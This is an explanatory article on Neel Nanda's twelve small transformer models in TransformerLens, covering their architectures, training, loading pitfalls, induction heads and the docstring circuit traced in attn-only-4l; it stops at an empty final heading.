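# Neel Nanda's toy language models in TransformerLens

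## What the twelve models are and how they were trained

Neel Nanda's toy language models are twelve very small transformers, the type of neural network behind today's large language models. Each has one to four layers and went through the same kind of training as a large model, learning to predict the next fragment of text in web pages and Python code. Nanda uploaded them in October 2022 for people learning or doing mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out from a trained network's weights which algorithms it has learned.

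The models load by short names such as attn-only-2l and gelu-1l in TransformerLens, a software library that Nanda wrote after leaving the interpretability team at the AI company Anthropic. The files are on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, under longer names that give the type of model, the number of layers, the width (512) and the training data. Nanda committed files for *SoLU_4L512W_C4_Code* on 20 October 2022, for *GELU_1L512W_C4_Code* on 23 October and for *Attn_Only_1L512W_C4_Code* on 26 October. The long names are almost the only documentation on the site. For example, *SoLU_1L512W_C4_Code* has no model card, although it was downloaded 23,007 times in one month. Nanda describes the set in the *Transformer Lens Main Demo Notebook*.

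### The parts of a small transformer

A transformer works on tokens, which are fragments of text from a fixed vocabulary. Common words are single tokens, while a rarer word such as "tokenized" splits into "token" and "ized". For the twelve models, Nanda started with the vocabulary of GPT-NeoX, a 20-billion-parameter model from the research group EleutherAI. He then deleted every token with two digits in a row, so the year 2013 becomes four tokens. Nanda hoped this would make arithmetic easier to learn and the models easier to interpret, and accepted that dates in ordinary text would become harder to predict.

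The model converts each token into a vector, here a list of 512 numbers, and adds another vector that encodes the token's position. This sum is the start of the residual stream, the running vector at each position that every layer reads from and adds to. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as a communication channel because it does no processing of its own. At any depth, it is its starting value plus the outputs of all the earlier layers, so a researcher reverse engineering the model can separate the sum and measure what each component contributed.

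Attention heads move information from one position to another. Each head has four weight matrices, Q, K, V and O. For a position i, the head compares the vector Q·xᵢ with the vector K·xⱼ at every position j up to and including i, and a function called softmax turns the resulting scores into weights Aᵢⱼ that add up to one. The head then adds

O · Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ · V · xⱼ

to the residual stream at position i. So Q and K settle where the information comes from, while V and O settle what the head copies and in what form, and a researcher can study the two questions separately. Because the weights must add up to one, a head with nothing useful to do still has to attend somewhere, and in practice it mostly attends to the first token. This is why Nanda trained the twelve models with a BOS token, a beginning-of-sequence marker placed before every input. TransformerLens adds it by default, and the models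 will probably break without it.

An MLP layer processes each position separately. It multiplies the residual stream vector by one matrix to get the inputs of a set of neurons, applies a fixed non-linear function (the activation function) to them, and multiplies the result by another matrix to get a vector of 512 numbers again. A standard transformer layer is an attention layer followed by an MLP layer, but attention-only models have no MLP layers.

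LayerNorm rescales the residual stream each time a layer reads from it. It shifts the vector's 512 numbers to mean zero, divides them by their standard deviation, and applies a learned scaling and shift. All of these steps except the division are linear, so an analyst can merge them into the neighbouring weight matrices without changing the model's behaviour. The division has to stay separate, which makes an exact account of a model's computation more complicated than the diagrams show.

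After the last layer, the unembedding matrix converts the residual stream at each position into logits, one score for every token in the vocabulary. Softmax turns the logits into probabilities for the next token.

### Why Nanda trained them

In 2021, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues had shown how much they could work out about transformers with only a few of these parts. A transformer with no layers predicts the next token from the current one alone, so at best it approximates the statistics of word pairs, such as "Barack" followed by "Obama". They could rewrite a model with one attention layer as a sum of paths from input token to output logit. One path carries the word-pair statistics, and each head adds "skip-trigrams", rules of the form "if A appeared earlier and the current token is B, make C more likely". Two layers allow composition, in which one head uses what a head in an earlier layer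 wrote to the residual stream. In two-layer models, the group discovered induction heads, which use composition to continue repeated sequences.

The public couldn't use the models in that paper, so anyone who wanted to repeat the analysis, or learn by doing it, had to train a transformer first. The paper's models were also attention-only, with at most two layers, and its authors called their lack of progress on MLP layers a major weakness of the work. The twelve models have up to four layers, and some include MLP layers.

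In 2022, Nanda made the case for studying such models, partly on the grounds that they are tractable. A language model's inputs and outputs are text, which people can read, and one or two layers leave little room for complexity to build up between them. In a one-layer model, each neuron's output goes only to the logits, so researchers can read its effect on the prediction directly from the weights.

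Nanda acknowledged that the goal is to understand real models, ideally ones as large as GPT-3, and that being easier to interpret does not by itself make toy models worth studying. He gave two other reasons to study them. First, toy models may contain circuits (sets of model parts that together carry out one behaviour) that recur in large models, where researchers can recognise them once they know what to look for. Second, researchers can use toy models to learn how to reverse engineer a transformer, including which concepts help, which tools work, and where they fail.

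Induction heads are the main evidence that circuits found in toy models recur in larger ones. They were first found in two-layer attention-only models, and Nanda reported that they had since appeared in every model the group had examined. This is a striking example, but only one, and people are more likely to write about toy circuits that transfer than about those that don't. Nanda was less sure that methods would transfer. Treating the residual stream as the central object had generalised well, in Nanda's judgement, but some techniques that worked well in toy models seemed to generalise less well. Overall, Nanda guessed that enough would carry over to justify a good deal of work, provided people tested each lesson on larger models. Nanda added that being wrong would also be informative, though the same is true of most open questions. The later work on neurons and sparse features is a better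 test of the guess than anything available in 2022.

Researchers still use models of this size to test methods. In *interpreting lm parameters*, the interpretability company Goodfire applied VPD, a technique for splitting a model's weights into small components, to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. Goodfire wanted a decomposition that still reproduces the model's output when an adversary chooses which components to remove. This test is demanding, so it makes sense to try it on a small model first.

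### Three families at four depths

The set consists of three families, each with one, two, three and four layers. All twelve have a residual stream of width 512.

| Family | Activation function | 1 layer | 2 layers | 3 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention-only | none (no MLP layers) | attn-only-1l | attn-only-2l | attn-only-3l | attn-only-4l |
| GELU | x·Φ(x) | gelu-1l | gelu-2l | gelu-3l | gelu-4l |
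| SoLU | x·softmax(x), then LayerNorm | solu-1l | solu-2l | solu-3l | solu-4l |

The gelu models use GELU, a standard activation function in language models. It is defined as x·Φ(x), where Φ(x) is the probability that a draw from a standard normal distribution falls below x. A strongly positive input passes through almost unchanged (2 becomes about 1.95), and a strongly negative one comes out near zero (−2 becomes about −0.05). GELU acts on each neuron independently of the others in the layer.

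SoLU, the softmax linear unit, makes the neurons compete. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, introduced it at Anthropic to deal with polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated things and so resist any simple description. Their leading explanation was superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has neurons by spreading each feature over many neurons. SoLU multiplies each neuron's input by its softmax weight among all the neurons in the layer, which penalises spreading:

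- SoLU(4, 0, 0, 0) ≈ (4, 0, 0, 0)
- SoLU(4, 1, 4, 1) ≈ (2, 0, 2, 0)
- SoLU(1, 1, 1, 1) = (¼, ¼, ¼, ¼)

A feature keeps its full size if it has a neuron to itself but shrinks to a quarter if it is spread evenly over four. This was meant to encourage training to give more features a neuron of their own. In blinded experiments, the share of neurons for which a person could quickly find a clear hypothesis rose from 35% to 60%, though the gain was smaller in the largest models.

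Models with SoLU alone performed like ordinary models 30–50% smaller. Adding a LayerNorm straight after the SoLU removed this penalty and kept the gain in readable neurons, so the solu models use LN(x·softmax(x)). However, the LayerNorm may partly undo the effect of SoLU. It ignores the overall size of its input, so if SoLU shrinks a whole vector because the activity in it is spread out, LayerNorm scales it back up. The denominator of the softmax cancels completely, making LN(x·softmax(x)) equal to LN(x·exp(x)). Elhage and colleagues concluded that part of the recovered performance probably came from superposition in small activations, and that SoLU may hide some features while making others easier to read. They still thought SoLU was a net benefit, but the large activations in a model like solu-1l don't show everything the layer computes.

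### Training, and which comparisons it allows

Nanda trained each model on 22 billion tokens, 80% from C4, a large collection of cleaned web text, and 20% from Python code. TransformerLens gives roughly the same total for GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model whose smallest version has far more layers than any of the twelve. Code has much stricter structure than English, and Nanda recommended starting with it when looking for behaviours to reverse engineer.

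Nanda also saved about 200 checkpoints for each model, which are copies of the weights at different points in training. Training covered 22 billion tokens, so there is one checkpoint for every 110 million tokens on average. Researchers can use them to study when a behaviour appeared as well as how it works.

By design, models of equal depth started from the same initial weights and trained on the same data in the same order. Gelu-2l and solu-2l therefore differ only in the activation function and the LayerNorm that comes with SoLU, and a difference between their neurons can't be due to one model having trained on more Python early on. The comparison between attn-only-2l and gelu-2l is nearly as direct, but the MLPs add about two million parameters per layer. If gelu-2l does something that attn-only-2l can't, the reason may be the MLPs in particular or just the extra capacity. Comparisons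 across depth hold width and data fixed, so they show what another layer makes possible, though only from one training run of each model.

Each of the twelve models was trained only once. Training is partly random, and a small early difference can lead two runs to different solutions. With one run per design, nobody can tell how much of a difference between gelu-2l and solu-2l comes from the activation function and how much from random variation between runs. Likewise, if a four-layer model has learned a task that a three-layer model hasn't, the extra layer may not be the reason.

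Sharing initial weights helps isolate the effect of the activation function, but it makes the models poor for testing universality, the idea that transformers in general converge on the same circuits. If the same circuit appears in gelu-2l and solu-2l, both may have learned it because of their shared starting point. Finding it in two models with unrelated initial weights would be stronger evidence of universality.

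Other groups have trained several copies of the same model. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) studied a two-layer attention-only model with 3 million parameters, then trained three more copies with different initial weights and a different order of data to see whether its results held. Stanford trained its replications of GPT-2 Small and GPT-2 Medium, which TransformerLens also includes, with five random seeds each and released 600 checkpoints per model. A claim about what transformers generally learn needs to be tested on several such copies or on unrelated models.

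### Counting the parameters of gelu-1l

Gelu-1l has a vocabulary of 48,262 tokens, inputs of up to 1,024 tokens, 8 attention heads of size 64 and 2,048 neurons. The numbers of heads and neurons follow the defaults in TransformerLens' *Coverage for transformer_lens/config/HookedTransformerConfig.py*, which are as many heads as fit into the width of the residual stream (512 ÷ 64 = 8) and four neurons for each of its dimensions (4 × 512 = 2,048).

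| Part of gelu-1l | Calculation | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Token embedding | 48,262 × 512 | 24,710,144 |
| Unembedding | 512 × 48,262 | 24,710,144 |
| Position embedding | 1,024 × 512 | 524,288 |
| Attention (Q, K, V, O) | 4 × 8 × 512 × 64 | 1,048,576 |
| MLP (in and out) | 2 × 512 × 2,048 | 2,097,152 |
| Biases and LayerNorm weights | | 7,680 |
| Total | | 53,097,984 |

At four bytes each, the parameters take up 212.4 million bytes. The weight file in Nanda's *GELU_1L512W_C4_Code* is 213 MB. The difference is probably the causal mask, a table of true-or-false values that stops heads from using later tokens. The file does contain an array of that type, and 1,024 × 1,024 one-byte entries would bring the total to 213.4 MB. The saved state of the optimizer, the algorithm that adjusts the weights during training, is a cleaner check. A common type of optimizer keeps two numbers for every parameter,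 which would take up 424.8 MB, and the file is 425 MB.

In gelu-1l, the embedding and unembedding hold about 49.4 million of the 53.1 million parameters, or 93%. The layer that people try to reverse engineer has only about 3.1 million. In a model with GPT-2 Small's dimensions and separate input and output matrices, the embedding and unembedding hold a little under half of the parameters.

Depth therefore adds little to the total parameter count. Each additional gelu layer adds 3.15 million parameters, so gelu-4l should have about 62.6 million, only 18% more than gelu-1l. The 254 MB weight file in Nanda's *GELU_4L512W_C4_Code* is consistent with this estimate. An attention-only layer adds about a third as many parameters as a gelu layer. The smallest of the twelve models, attn-only-1l, has a 205 MB file in Nanda's *Attn_Only_1L512W_C4_Code / model_final.pth*, and nearly all of it is token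 embedding and unembedding weights.

### Nanda's other small models

Nanda trained two further series that are easy to confuse with the twelve because their names follow the same pattern. One consists of the larger SoLU models, solu-6l, solu-8l, solu-10l and solu-12l. Nanda trained them on 30 billion tokens of the same mixture of web text and code, and TransformerLens lists them at 40, 100, 200 and 340 million parameters, excluding embeddings. Solu-10l has a width of 1,280, which gives about 197 million parameters in its ten layers and about 320 million in total, in line with the 1.3 GB weight file in Nanda's *SoLU_10L1280W_C4_Code*. Gelu-1l has 3 million parameters without embeddings and 53 million with them, so a reader may see either figure given as its size.

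The solu-*-pile models are an older series with one, two, four, six, eight, ten and twelve layers. Nanda trained them on 15 billion tokens of the Pile, a large and varied dataset that includes code. The three smallest all have about 13 million parameters outside the embeddings, so the shallower ones have to be wider. The two-layer model has a width of 736, which caused a known bug because 736 is not a multiple of the head size of 64, and the model's eleven heads cover only 704 dimensions. The final normalisation in the same model also doesn't shift the mean to zero.

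Solu-2l and solu-2l-pile have the same number of layers and the same activation function, but they differ in width, training data and number of training tokens. Any of these could cause a difference in their behaviour.

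## Loading the models and finding induction heads

TransformerLens loads any of the twelve models with one line of Python:

`model = HookedTransformer.from_pretrained("attn-only-2l")`

`HookedTransformer` is the library's transformer implementation. It attaches a named "hook" to each important intermediate value so researchers can read or change it. Its `from_pretrained` function translates a model's short name into a Hugging Face repository, here Nanda's *Attn_Only_2L512W_C4_Code*, and downloads a configuration file and about 210 MB of trained weights. The repository also holds the weights from before training, in *model_init.pth*, which are useful as a control.

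To load one of the roughly 200 checkpoints instead, the user specifies its position in order with `checkpoint_index` or its label with `checkpoint_value`. According to TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.loading_from_pretrained module*, the label is the number of training steps or tokens, depending on the model, and `get_checkpoint_labels` returns the full list of labels.

### What happens to the weights

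By default, the loaded weights differ from those in the file, although the model's predictions stay the same. The main change is that TransformerLens folds LayerNorm's learned scaling w and shift b into the matrices that follow it. If x̂ is the residual stream vector after the centring and division, a head's key is

K·(w ⊙ x̂ + b) = (K·diag(w))·x̂ + K·b

where ⊙ multiplies the two vectors number by number. TransformerLens replaces K with K·diag(w), adds K·b to the bias, and does the same for every other matrix that reads from the residual stream.

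TransformerLens also centres the weights that write to the residual stream, because LayerNorm would subtract the mean anyway. It centres the unembedding too, because adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. Loading attn-only-2l with different settings can therefore produce different numbers inside the same model. Setting `fold_ln=False` turns off LayerNorm folding.

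The user runs `logits, cache = model.run_with_cache(tokens)` to get the model's output and a cache of its intermediate values, stored by name. For example, `cache["pattern", 0]` contains the attention weights of all eight heads in the first layer, with one axis for the position that attends and another for the position it attends to. The full cache can use too much memory on larger models, so TransformerLens also lets the user save only selected values and stop the run after a given layer.

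### Two common loading mistakes

TransformerLens adds the BOS token only when the input is a string. Users who pass token numbers directly, as in the induction test below, have to add it themselves. Otherwise attention heads use the first real token as a resting position, and the model tends to lose information about that token. It is also a mistake to let the library add a BOS token to a fragment from the middle of a prompt. TransformerLens' *Coverage for transformer_lens/HookedTransformer.py* (2026) traces most off-by-one position errors to this and recommends `prepend_bos=False` for fragments.

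The other mistake is to follow the loading instructions on Hugging Face. The page for Nanda's solu-1l suggests a command that uses AutoModel, a loader from Hugging Face's Transformers library. The site generates these commands automatically, and this one will probably fail. AutoModel expects weight files with standard names and a configuration in the Transformers format, which identifies an architecture the library implements. Nanda's weights are in a file called model_final.pth, and TransformerLens distinguishes models that work with AutoModel from those Nanda trained, which are less integrated with Hugging Face.

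### Support in TransformerLens 3

This difference has mattered more since version 3 of the library. *TransformerLens 3.0* (Larson, 2026) announced a new loader, TransformerBridge, which wraps a model's Hugging Face implementation instead of rebuilding the model inside TransformerLens. This makes new architectures much easier to add, but it requires a Hugging Face implementation, and the twelve models were built for the older system.

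HookedTransformer still works throughout version 3, so `from_pretrained("attn-only-2l")` is still the dependable way to load the model. The maintainers intend to remove HookedTransformer in the next major version. TransformerLens' *Model Tables* presents the removal as settled, while Larson wrote that the decision was not yet official. The TransformerLens migration guide doesn't mention the twelve models, and it is unclear whether they will load in version 4. Anyone who depends on them should record which version of the library they used. TransformerLens' *Contributing* warns that the main acceptance tests for HookedTransformer are switched off and that changes to its internals need extra care, so there is already some risk of bugs.

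The bridge also leaves weights unprocessed unless the user calls `enable_compatibility_mode()`. Someone who adapts an old notebook and skips that call may get different residual stream values without seeing an error.

### How an induction head works

Suppose a news article has " Michael" at position 10 and " Jordan" at position 11, and " Michael" appears again at position 60. Many surnames could follow, but the article has already supplied the likely one. A two-layer attention-only model can use it as follows:

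1. In the first layer, a previous-token head at position 11 attends to position 10. It writes "the token before this one was Michael" into the residual stream at position 11, which already contains " Jordan".
2. In the second layer, an induction head at position 60 forms a query from the current token, " Michael". Its keys come from what the previous-token head wrote, so the query matches position 11.
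3. The induction head copies " Jordan" from position 11 to position 60, which raises the logit for " Jordan" as the next token.

The first head handles the shift by one position. If the second head matched tokens by their own identity, it would attend to the earlier " Michael" and copy the wrong word. Instead, it uses the first head's output to build its keys, which researchers call K-composition.

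A one-layer attention-only model can't do this. All the heads in a layer read the residual stream at the same time, so none of them can use another's output. The key at position 11 contains " Jordan" and its position, but nothing about the token before it. A one-layer model could still learn that " Michael" should attend to any earlier " Jordan", which is one of the skip-trigrams described above. The model has to store a separate rule like this for each pair of tokens, whereas an induction head works for pairs that the model has never seen together.

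### The QK and OV circuits

The weights themselves can show whether two heads work in this way. Leaving out biases, the score that a head gives to position j from position i, before softmax, is

(Q·xᵢ)ᵀ(K·xⱼ) / √64 = xᵢᵀ(QᵀK)xⱼ / 8

Q and K therefore matter only through the product QᵀK, the QK circuit, which sets where the head attends. O and V matter only through the product OV, the OV circuit, which sets what it copies. In attn-only-2l both products are 512 × 512 matrices. (TransformerLens stores the matrices transposed, so in its code the products are `W_Q @ W_K.T` and `W_V @ W_O`.)

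To express the circuits in terms of tokens, let E be the embedding matrix and U the unembedding, and let the subscripts 1 and 2 stand for the previous-token head and the induction head. Two products then correspond to the second and third steps above:

- **Matching:** EᵀQ₂ᵀK₂O₁V₁E. Each entry gives the strength of the match between a current token a and a position whose previous token was b.
- **Copying:** UO₂V₂E. Each entry gives the amount by which attending to token a raises the logit of token b.

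In an induction circuit, both matrices should have their largest values on the diagonal, where a and b are the same token. Each matrix has 48,262² entries (about 2.3 billion) and would take up more than 9 GB, so TransformerLens keeps the factors separate and computes only the parts a researcher asks for.

These products only approximate attn-only-2l, because LayerNorm still divides the activations at each position by their standard deviation. This varies between positions, so it can change how a head distributes its attention. Researchers usually treat the standard deviation as a constant, which *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) calls an imperfect approximation.

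### The repeated-token test

The standard way to find induction heads is to give the model 50 random tokens and then the same 50 again. The sequence is new, so the model can't have memorised it, and only the first copy helps to predict the second. TransformerLens demonstrates the test on GPT-2 Small, where the loss falls sharply at the halfway point. This version runs it on attn-only-2l:

```python
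import torch
half = torch.randint(1000, 10000, (10, 50))
bos = torch.full((10, 1), model.tokenizer.bos_token_id)
tokens = torch.cat([bos, half, half], dim=1)
logits, cache = model.run_with_cache(tokens)
pattern = cache["pattern", 1]
stripe = pattern.diagonal(-49, dim1=-2, dim2=-1)
scores = stripe[..., 2:].mean(dim=(0, 2))
```

The first measurement is the loss on each copy. Guessing uniformly over the vocabulary gives a loss of ln 48,262 ≈ 10.8. A model trained on real text may do worse on the first copy, because its predictions favor tokens that would make sense in real text. On the second copy, every token except the first is predictable.

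The loss can fall without induction. A one-layer model can raise the logits of all the tokens that have already appeared without identifying which one comes next. If it spread its probability evenly over the 50 tokens in the sequence, its loss would be ln 50 ≈ 3.9. A loss well below this means the model is also using their order. Running attn-only-1l on the same input is an easy way to see the difference.

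The second measurement finds the heads responsible. The earlier copy of each token is 50 positions back, so the token that followed it is 49 positions back. The last two lines of the code average each second-layer head's attention to that position over the second copy. A perfect induction head would score 1, and a head that spread its attention evenly would score about 0.014. Real heads fall in between, since many attend to the BOS token some of the time. A head that always attended 49 positions back would also score high, so the test is worth repeating with a different length.

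*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) defines an induction head by this behaviour on repeated random tokens rather than by its weights, because weights are much harder to analyse in large models with MLP layers. In the models studied, induction heads formed early in training, in a narrow window between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens. Running the test on successive checkpoints of attn-only-2l shows when they form in that model.

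### What attention scores leave out

The induction score measures only where a head attends. The head might copy something else from that position, or the rest of the model might not use its output. Ablation tests whether the model depends on the head. The researcher sets the head's output to zero, runs the same tokens again and checks how much the loss on the second copy rises.

A large effect on the loss doesn't by itself identify an induction head. In the TransformerLens demonstration, removing one first-layer head from GPT-2 Small raised the loss on a sentence from 4.00 to 5.45, but a first-layer head can't be the second half of an induction circuit. arena-in-12-weeks' *Opening the box* suggests also ablating a head with a low induction score, for comparison, and checking that this harms predictions on the second copy less.

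Ablation shows that the circuit needs a head, but not what the head does. For example, removing the previous-token head should also ruin the predictions on the second copy of a repeated sequence, although that head has a low induction score. Setting a head's output to zero may also put the model in a state that never occurs in normal use. If several induction heads do the same job, removing one may have little effect. The case for an induction circuit is strongest when the attention scores, the ablations and the weight products all identify the same heads.

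Evidence this complete exists mostly for small models. Olsson and colleagues argued that induction heads are responsible for most in-context learning, which they measured as the fall in loss between early and late tokens in a text. They rated their evidence as strong and causal for small attention-only models, but only medium and correlational for large models.

### The ARENA exercises

Many people learn these methods from ARENA, a training course for AI safety engineers. Its exercise 1.2 has four parts:

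1. Students learn to load a model in TransformerLens, run it and read attention patterns from the cache.
2. They look for induction heads in a two-layer attention-only model. They write scores for simple types of head, such as previous-token heads, then run the repeated-token test and add an induction score.
3. They use hooks to repeat the search on GPT-2 Small, measure how much each head contributes to the correct logit, and ablate heads.
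4. They reverse engineer the circuit from the weights, using the QK and OV products and measures of composition between heads.

arena-in-12-weeks, an unofficial companion to the course, treats the first two parts as the core and the last as demanding extra work. *See the circuit, then prove it*, another unofficial guide, presents the exercise as a progression from clues in attention patterns to evidence from interventions and weights.

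The two-layer model in the exercise has the file name attn_only_2L_half. It is a different model from attn-only-2l, although their names and descriptions are almost the same. The script *induction_experiment.py* reuses the exercise model and contains its full configuration.

| | attn-only-2l | ARENA's attn_only_2L_half |
|---|---|---|
| Width | 512 | 768 |
| Heads per layer | 8 | 12 |
| Vocabulary | 48,262 tokens | 50,278 tokens |
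| Maximum input | 1,024 tokens | 2,048 tokens |
| LayerNorm | yes | none |
| Position information | added to the residual stream | given only to queries and keys |

Without LayerNorm, the logits are a sum of contributions from the token embedding and the heads, and the matrix products above need no approximation.

When position vectors are part of the residual stream, as in attn-only-2l, a model can build an induction head in a second way. A first-layer head at the later " Michael" attends to the earlier one and copies its position, and a second-layer head then uses that position to attend to the token after the earlier " Michael". ARENA's model can't do this because the values its heads copy start out with no position information. Students using it can therefore concentrate on K-composition, but anyone repeating the exercise on attn-only-2l would need to check for both mechanisms.

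The width and number of heads matter less, but they match those of a GPT-2 Small layer, so students see the same array shapes when they move on to that model. The larger residual stream also gives tokens and head outputs more room to occupy separate directions, which may make the circuit easier to read.

Callum McDougall, who wrote the ARENA tutorial, uploaded the weights to the repository *attn_only_2L_half*, which doesn't identify who trained the model. "Half" probably refers to half precision, which uses two bytes per number. The configuration implies about 83.5 million parameters, which would take up 167 MB at that precision. Two attention masks stored at the same precision would bring the total to 184 MB, the actual file size.

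ARENA also has exercises on sparse autoencoders (SAEs), networks that rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few learned features. One of these exercises may use attn-only-2l. McDougall's *arena-demos-attn2l* contains an SAE for the first attention layer of a model identified only as "attn2l". Its weights take up 33.7 MB, close to the size of an SAE with 512 inputs and 8,192 features (2 × 512 × 8,192 × 4 bytes ≈ 33.6 MB). With 768 inputs, an SAE of that size would have about 5,500 features, an unusual number, so this one probably doesn't belong to the model from exercise 1.2. Attn-only-2l has the right width, but another two-layer model could have it too.

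Redwood Research's redwood_attn_2l is another two-layer attention-only model that is easy to mistake for attn-only-2l, especially since Nanda's account hosts a copy as *redwood-attn-only-2l*.

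## Circuits traced in the attention-only models

Heimersheim and Janiak (2023), in *A circuit for Python docstrings in a 4-layer attention-only transformer*, traced a circuit in attn-only-4l that needs three heads working in sequence, one more than an induction circuit. They had searched Python code for predictions that this model made much better than a similar three-layer model, and the clearest example they found was in docstrings.

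### The docstring task

A docstring is the description that follows the first line of a Python function. In one common style it lists the function's arguments in order, each on a line starting with `:param`. Here is a prompt of this kind, with the argument names that Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, used as an example:

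```python
def f(self, files, obj, state, size, shape, option):
    """river metal season

    :param state: winter glass
    :param size: music board
    :param
```

The right continuation is `shape`, which follows `size` in the definition. Argument names and descriptions are random words, so remembering real code doesn't help.

On an easier version, where the documented arguments come first in the definition, attn-only-4l was right about 75% of the time. It could find the answer by looking up `size` in the definition and predicting the next argument, by counting lines and predicting the third argument on the third line, or by ruling out the arguments already documented and preferring early ones among the rest. Heimersheim and Janiak were quite certain that the model both looked up the order and counted lines to some degree. To isolate the lookup, they added arguments such as `files` and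 `obj`. In the prompt above, counting lines gives `state` and ruling out documented arguments gives `files`, so only the lookup gives `shape`. The model's accuracy on these harder prompts was 56%, compared with 17% for guessing among six names.

They measured success by the logit of the correct name minus the highest logit among the wrong names. The full model averaged about 0.5, a narrow margin. This measure covers only the choice between names, and they did not study how the model works out that an argument name should come next.

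### Finding the heads by activation patching

Activation patching copies an activation from one run of the model into another. Heimersheim and Janiak ran attn-only-4l on a clean prompt and on a corrupted one with some argument names changed, then reran the clean prompt with a single activation overwritten by its corrupted value. If the logit difference falls, that activation carried information about the changed names and the model used it. They patched the residual stream first, one layer and position at a time, to see where the information was. Then they patched each head's output at each position to see which head had moved it. They used 50 prompts and three kinds of corruption. (Layers and heads count from zero, so head 1.4 is the fifth head in the second layer.)

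**Changing `shape` in the definition.** Until layer 3, the information stays at the position of `shape` in the definition. After layer 3, only the last position matters, so a head in layer 3 must have copied the information there. Patching single heads pointed to 3.0 and 3.6. From the last position, both heads attend to all the argument names in the definition, but about twice as much to the correct one. Heimersheim and Janiak called these heads argument movers.

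When `state` and `size` were changed in the definition, nearly all of the effect came from `size`. In layer 1, head 1.4 moves the identity of `size` to the comma after it, and in layer 2, head 2.0 moves it from the comma to the position of `shape`. Both heads attend to the last few tokens rather than only to the previous one.

When `state` and `size` were changed in the docstring, again only `size` mattered. In layer 1, head 1.4 copies `size` to the last position. This time it acts as an induction head, since the current token is `param` and `size` followed an earlier `param`.

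After layer 2, the last position and the position of `shape` in the definition both hold the information "size". The argument movers match these positions and copy `shape`.

| Head | Writes at | Attends to | What it contributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | `size` in the docstring | `param` before it | marks `size` as following `param` |
| 1.4 | last `param` | `size` in the docstring | the name to look up |
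| 1.4 | comma after `size` in the definition | `size` in the definition | first step towards `shape` |
| 2.0 | `shape` in the definition | the comma before it | marks `shape` as following `size` |
| 3.0, 3.6 | last `param` | `shape` in the definition | the answer |

Patching can't detect a head whose output is the same in both runs. Head 0.2 is an example, because `param` comes before the argument name in both the clean and corrupted docstrings. Heimersheim and Janiak found it by changing `param` and checking the attention patterns in layer 0. They were less confident about this head than about the other heads.

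The choice of replacement words matters too. They once got confusing results after swapping `param` for `arg`, not realising that the model treats `param` specially. The direction of patching also matters, because putting corrupted activations into a clean run reveals heads that are all needed together but can miss heads that can substitute for each other. Putting clean activations into a corrupted run has the opposite strengths, so they ran both.

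### What direct logit attribution would show

Direct logit attribution is a cheaper method that needs only one run. The residual stream at the last position is a sum of head outputs, so the logit difference is a sum too:

logit(shape) − logit(files) = (1/σ) · Σₕ (u_shape − u_files) · h + (embedding and bias terms)

Here h is the output of one head at the last position, u is a token's vector in the unembedding matrix, and σ is the standard deviation that the final LayerNorm divides by. Each term in the sum is one head's direct contribution.

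In the docstring circuit, direct logit attribution would pick out heads 3.0 and 3.6, which are in the last layer and can affect the answer only through the logits. It would miss head 2.0's part in the circuit, because that head acts at the position of `shape` in the definition, and its output there reaches the last position only through the argument movers. Heimersheim and Janiak relied on patching, which does find it. Direct attribution can also mislead when a later component erases what an earlier one wrote. Janiak co-wrote a post on such a case in gelu-4l, *An adversarial example for Direct Logit Attribution*.

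### A head that gets position from the causal mask

The docstring contains two earlier `param` tokens, the first followed by `state` and the second by `size`. A plain induction head would attend equally to both names, but head 1.4 attends much more strongly to the later one. Position embeddings don't seem to explain much of this difference, because the attention pattern hardly changed when Heimersheim and Janiak swapped the embeddings of the two positions.

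The information seems to come instead from head 0.4, which gives roughly the same score to every token it can attend to. Because the causal mask hides later tokens, a head with constant scores at position i gives each of the i + 1 visible tokens a weight of 1/(i + 1). This weight is about 0.09 at position 10 and 0.02 at position 40, which lets later heads distinguish early positions from late ones. When the two researchers swapped head 0.4's attention patterns between the two names, head 1.4's preference changed accordingly. Nanda had seen a similar mechanism in a model trained without position embeddings, but attn-only-4l uses the mask this way even though it has them.

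### How much the circuit explains

Two other heads support the circuit. Patching head 0.5 changed the logit difference by up to 1.1, but the head does little except transform the embedding of the current token. Forcing it to attend only to that token reduced the logit difference by less than 0.1. Head 1.2 appears to reduce the argument movers' attention to names in the docstring, so that they copy `size` less often, but its effect is small.

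To test their account, Heimersheim and Janiak kept only the eight heads described so far and replaced the outputs of the other 24 with corrupted values. Accuracy was 42%, compared with 56% for the full model. They described the circuit as recovering up to half of the model's performance, though by accuracy it recovers nearly two-thirds of the model's improvement over chance. The circuit looks worse by logit difference, which Conmy and colleagues later measured at −0.62 for the same eight heads, meaning that on average a wrong name had a higher logit than the correct one.

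Adding head 1.0 raised accuracy to 48%, and then adding heads 0.1 and 2.3 raised it to 58%, slightly above the full model. That isn't strong evidence that the eleven heads reproduce what the model does, because a circuit can gain accuracy just by leaving out heads that lower it on these prompts. Removing heads 0.0 and 2.2 from the full model, for example, raised its accuracy to 72%. The test also covered only the choice of heads, and Heimersheim and Janiak had no software for checking that the heads interact through the connections they proposed.

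### Does the task need four layers?

The circuit suggests that the task doesn't need a fourth layer, even though the three-layer attention-only model failed at it. Its longest chains have three heads in sequence, which would fit in three layers. One chain runs through 0.2, 1.4 and an argument mover on the docstring side, and the other through 1.4, 2.0 and an argument mover on the definition side.

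A reader raised the three-layer model's failure in the comments, and the authors replied that it seemed to be a coincidence. They expected a three-layer model with more width or more heads to learn the task, and had since found that three-layer GELU models "can do the task just fine". Nanda suggested that a three-layer architecture could do the task but that this model may have lacked the data or capacity to learn it, since the models are narrow and saw little Python in training.

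The GELU result shows that the task doesn't need four layers of attention, but three may be enough only with the help of the MLP layers. Heimersheim and Janiak also chose the task by searching for cases where one four-layer model beat one three-layer model, and such a search will turn up chance differences from training along with real effects of depth.

### One head, several functions

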